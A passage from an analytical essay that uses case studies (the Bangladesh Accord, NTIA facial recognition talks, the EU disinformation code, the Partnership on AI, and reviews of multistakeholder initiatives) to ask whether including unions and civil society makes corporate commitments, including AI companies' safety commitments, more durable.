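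The two programmes differ much more in what came next. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Some of its members formed a voluntary successor, Nirapon, which moved its operations out of Bangladesh after a court dispute there. In June 2017 the Accord's global unions and the first of its brands signed a transitional agreement, which replaced the original in 2018. Unions and brands then signed international agreements in 2021 and 2023. The Accord has therefore lasted more than 13 years in some form, compared with about five and a half for the Alliance.

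The agreement only partly survived. The Bangladeshi government and factory owners wanted the foreign inspectors gone, and in 2020 a new national council took over the inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on the council's board, so the unions' share of the votes fell from a half to a third.

### What the unions added

The unions used the powers the Accord gave them. In 2016 they brought arbitration cases against two brands that had allegedly failed to make their suppliers repair factories on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million. In 2021, when the binding agreement was about to run out, the global unions said they would leave the new council unless the brands signed another one. The brands asked for a three-month extension and then signed. This is the best example of outsiders winning renewal by threatening to resign.

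The Accord worked partly because the unions had a contract. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the safety improvements to worker representatives' real power in running the Accord, the requirement that brands stop buying from unsafe suppliers, and the fact that the agreement was legally binding. The Nation also emphasised that brands were formally liable for conditions at their suppliers for the first time. Nobody tried giving unions half of the votes without any power of enforcement, or making the terms enforceable in court without a union as a party, so it is hard to tell how much union inclusion and enforceability each contributed.

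The two features also depended on each other. An arbitration clause is of little use if only companies can invoke it, because brands rarely want to sue one another over a supplier's fire safety. Without the clause, the unions could only have complained. It may therefore be a mistake to ask how much of the Accord's success each feature explains.

The unions had pushed for a binding agreement, so its legal force may have resulted from including them. If so, a researcher who subtracted the effect of legal force would underestimate the effect of inclusion. But the unions were bargaining weeks after a disaster that had appalled the brands' customers, and would probably have got much less a year earlier.

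The companies also chose which programme to join. Walmart and Gap declined to sign the Accord, objecting particularly to the legal liability. The brands that signed may have been more willing to spend money on safety, or more exposed to pressure from European unions and campaigners, and so might have kept their commitments longer under any agreement. The Alliance might also have done less if the Accord had not been inspecting nearby factories to standards the two programmes had agreed to share.

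Unions outside the Accord did less well. Anner reports that workers registered about 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but the government then began to reject many more applications. A seat on an international committee evidently gave workers little protection at home.

### The walkout from the facial recognition talks

The American talks on facial recognition show what can happen when outsiders can take part but cannot block an agreement. In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, announced that it would bring companies and privacy advocates together to write a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* lists the meetings, which began in February 2014, and the drafts. The advocates could propose text, join working groups and comment on everything, but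 they could not stop the companies from agreeing on a text without them.

In June 2015, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. They represented groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Consumer Watchdog and CDT, the digital rights group that later attended many of the AI meetings. They wrote in a joint statement, released by another digital rights group, EFF (2015), that people should at least be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of identifying them by name. The companies had not agreed even to this after 16 months.

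EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required companies to ask for consent before using facial recognition commercially. Many firms were asking for it anyway. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, told reporters that most leading companies turned the technology on only if customers chose it, and that their trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies had (quoted in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). The companies may have been willing to ask for consent but not to promise that they always would.

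The walkout did not end the talks. Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reports that NTIA was disappointed but planned to carry on. A year later, the remaining participants agreed on a three-page text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. It uses the word "encouraged" nine times. It doesn't recommend that companies ask for consent before collecting face data, it excludes security uses such as catching shoplifters, and it names no company that has agreed to follow it.

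An advertising trade group told reporters that it was better informed because of the talks, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. The advocates who had quit the talks thought the text gave individuals no real protection. In Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), they said the text's only merit was that it helped make the case for legislation.

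The advocates left because the text was already going to be weak. Grant (2015) argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that the companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain them. Consumer Watchdog attributed this to the lack of a new federal privacy law, which the code was supposed to accompany but Congress never passed. If a law had been on the way, the same participants might have produced a stronger code.

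Illinois law, which lets individuals sue, did have an effect. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users who said the company had used their faces without consent. Later that year Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system. The NTIA text, meanwhile, has never been withdrawn, and no company can be said to have broken it.

### Europe's disinformation code

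In 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms and advertisers to write a code of practice against disinformation. A separate "sounding board" of academics, journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups could comment on the text but not write it. That September the board unanimously rejected the code, saying it had no clear commitments, measurable goals or means of enforcement and did not amount to self-regulation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed it a few weeks later without fixing these problems.

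The Commission's 2020 review of the code found many of the faults the board had criticized, including the lack of common measures of success. A much longer and far more precise version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and regular reports. Outsiders had only commented on the earlier code, but fact-checkers and civil society groups were among the 34 signatories of the new one and could sit with the platforms on a permanent task force.

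But the EU was also about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, and the Commission intended the new code to be one way for them to show they were doing so. We can't know whether the platforms accepted 128 measures because of the critics or because of the coming law. The Commission had also spent four years learning what was wrong with the first version.

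Neither the involvement of outsiders nor the law kept every company in the code. Twitter left in May 2023, after Elon Musk had bought it, although the Act still applied to it. In January 2025, when the code was about to gain formal status under the Act, Google told the Commission that it would not adopt the fact-checking measures. Other platforms also dropped some measures. The code gained its formal status that July, so it has lasted, but companies had first dropped some of the parts they liked least. The same could happen to AI commitments when a legislature prepares to give them legal effect, because a company that readily signed a vague promise may reconsider it once its compliance will be audited.

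### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices with non-profits and academics. Non-profits eventually made up more than half of its members and held as many board seats as companies did. Members could hold discussions, do research and publish guidance, but they had no power over what a company did with its products.

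Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support.

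The Partnership carried on, and in 2023 it published guidance on releasing powerful models safely. No company seems to have left or changed course because of the resignation. This is weak evidence about commitments, because there was no specific company promise that Access Now's departure could have damaged. But it does show that a single resignation does little harm to an organisation with dozens of other non-profit members. All nine privacy advocates left the facial recognition talks together and still could not stop them. In Bangladesh the unions' threat worked because the brands had no other unions to turn to and because an agreement without unions would have been a different kind of agreement.

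### Studies of many schemes

Individual cases can mislead, so it would help to know whether inclusive schemes generally do better. Beisheim and Dingwerth tested their ideas on only one scheme, the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes guidelines for companies' social and environmental reports. But they did compare firms with different levels of involvement in it.

| | All multinationals | Member firms | Firms in the group that drafted the indicators | Firms leading its subgroups |
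|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a registered report | 1.7% | 40% | 81% | 71% |
| Number of reports | 1,966 | 246 | 61 | 14 |
| Reports claiming the highest level of adherence | 15% | 32% | 38% | 43% |

Firms that helped write the guidelines were far more likely to use them. Beisheim and Dingwerth attribute this to a sense of ownership, arguing that the groups of firms did not differ systematically in their attitudes to reporting. That is hard to believe, because a firm that dislikes such reports is unlikely to volunteer for months of drafting indicators for them. The last column is also fragile, because with 14 reports, 43% means six, and one fewer would have put the subgroup leaders below the rest of the drafting group.

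More importantly for AI, the table shows what happens when a scheme includes the firms that have to follow its rules, but not whether also including unions or campaigners made those firms behave better. If anything, it supports letting AI companies help write their own commitments, as governments already do.

Beisheim and Dingwerth cite other research that comes closer to the question. According to one account, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, did better than its counterpart for fish partly because it was more inclusive. The fishery scheme set up a stakeholder council only after disappointing results. But forests and fisheries differ in many other ways, and many forest owners hardly felt that the timber scheme was theirs, so the industry started rival schemes.

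The broadest review, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), is much more negative. It covers 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups jointly set standards that affect human rights. Examples include Fairtrade and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with privacy and free expression online. More than 10,000 companies took part in the initiatives. After a decade of research, the non-profit concluded that they are useful for learning and building trust but have failed to protect people from abuse.

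It found that 98% of the initiatives that disclosed who governs them included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. Campaign groups often lacked the staff to keep up with slow, technical meetings, and usually needed companies' votes to change anything. The checks were also weak, as most initiatives required no unannounced audits, and only half of those that monitored their members published the reports online. Some companies withdrew when they didn't want to fix a problem.

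MSI Integrity judged the 40 initiatives mostly by their public rules and documents because it lacked the resources to measure the effects of all of them on the ground. Its conclusion therefore rests partly on missing evidence. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on people in the previous five years, and initiatives that never measured their results may still have done some good.

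The review also can't show what civil society participation adds, because nearly every initiative had it, so there were too few without it to compare. It does show that having campaigners on the board is not enough. Several of these initiatives have existed since the 1990s, so a scheme can last for decades without anyone knowing whether it works. MSI Integrity sees more promise in programmes that workers design themselves and can enforce in law. These combine inclusion with legal force, as the Accord did.

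### Why inclusion is hard to isolate

Three other factors tend to change along with inclusion, and each affects how long a commitment lasts.

Legal force is the most obvious confounding factor. The Accord gave outsiders votes and a right to arbitration, and the second disinformation code arrived alongside a law. The facial recognition talks and the Partnership on AI gave outsiders a voice but no legal power. If the Accord and the code did better, inclusion, legal force or both could explain it.

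Who chooses to sign matters just as much, and can make an inclusive scheme look much better than a closed one even if inclusion changes no company's conduct. Suppose 50 companies care about safety and 80% of them would keep any promise, while another 50 don't care and only 20% of them would. An inclusive scheme attracts 40 of the first group and ten of the second, and a closed scheme attracts ten of the first and 40 of the second. Of the 50 members in each scheme, 34 keep their promises in the inclusive one and 16 in the closed one.

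Differences in strictness can mislead in the other direction. A commitment that only encourages companies to consider things can last indefinitely. If outsiders win stricter terms, companies will find them harder to keep and be more tempted to leave, so inclusion may seem to make commitments less durable.

All three problems affect the most important comparison here, between the EU's code of practice for AI and the American commitments. Hundreds of outsiders could comment on the code, but outsiders had little or no reported part in the American texts of 2023 and 2026, and only the code is backed by a law with fines. The code is also far more detailed, which probably discouraged some companies from signing. Meta signed both American texts but refused the code, and xAI, which signed the accord, accepted only one chapter of the code.

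Age makes the comparison harder still. The White House commitments have formally lasted more than three years and the EU's code less than a year and a half, but only because the code is newer. Nobody has scored companies on the code in the way that researchers scored them on the White House commitments, so the two can't be compared on compliance.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the White House commitments and the code, so differences in how they treat the two can't come from differences in who signed. Anthropic is the most interesting case because it weakened its own pause pledge in February 2026. Under the code's safety chapter, companies are also expected to hold back a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable, and Anthropic can't remove that expectation by rewriting its own policy. It could leave the code, but the Act behind it would still apply.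 However, Anthropic still sets many of its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the obstacle to leaving is the law, which would exist even if no outsider had commented on the code.

The Bangladesh and Brussels cases can't separate the effect of outsiders from the effect of law, but a government could run an experiment that would. It could, for instance, ask several companies to make the same promise and give outside groups access to the test results of a randomly chosen half of them. After two years, it could check which promises were still in force and which companies had kept them. The result would be rough because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and companies might refuse to take part.
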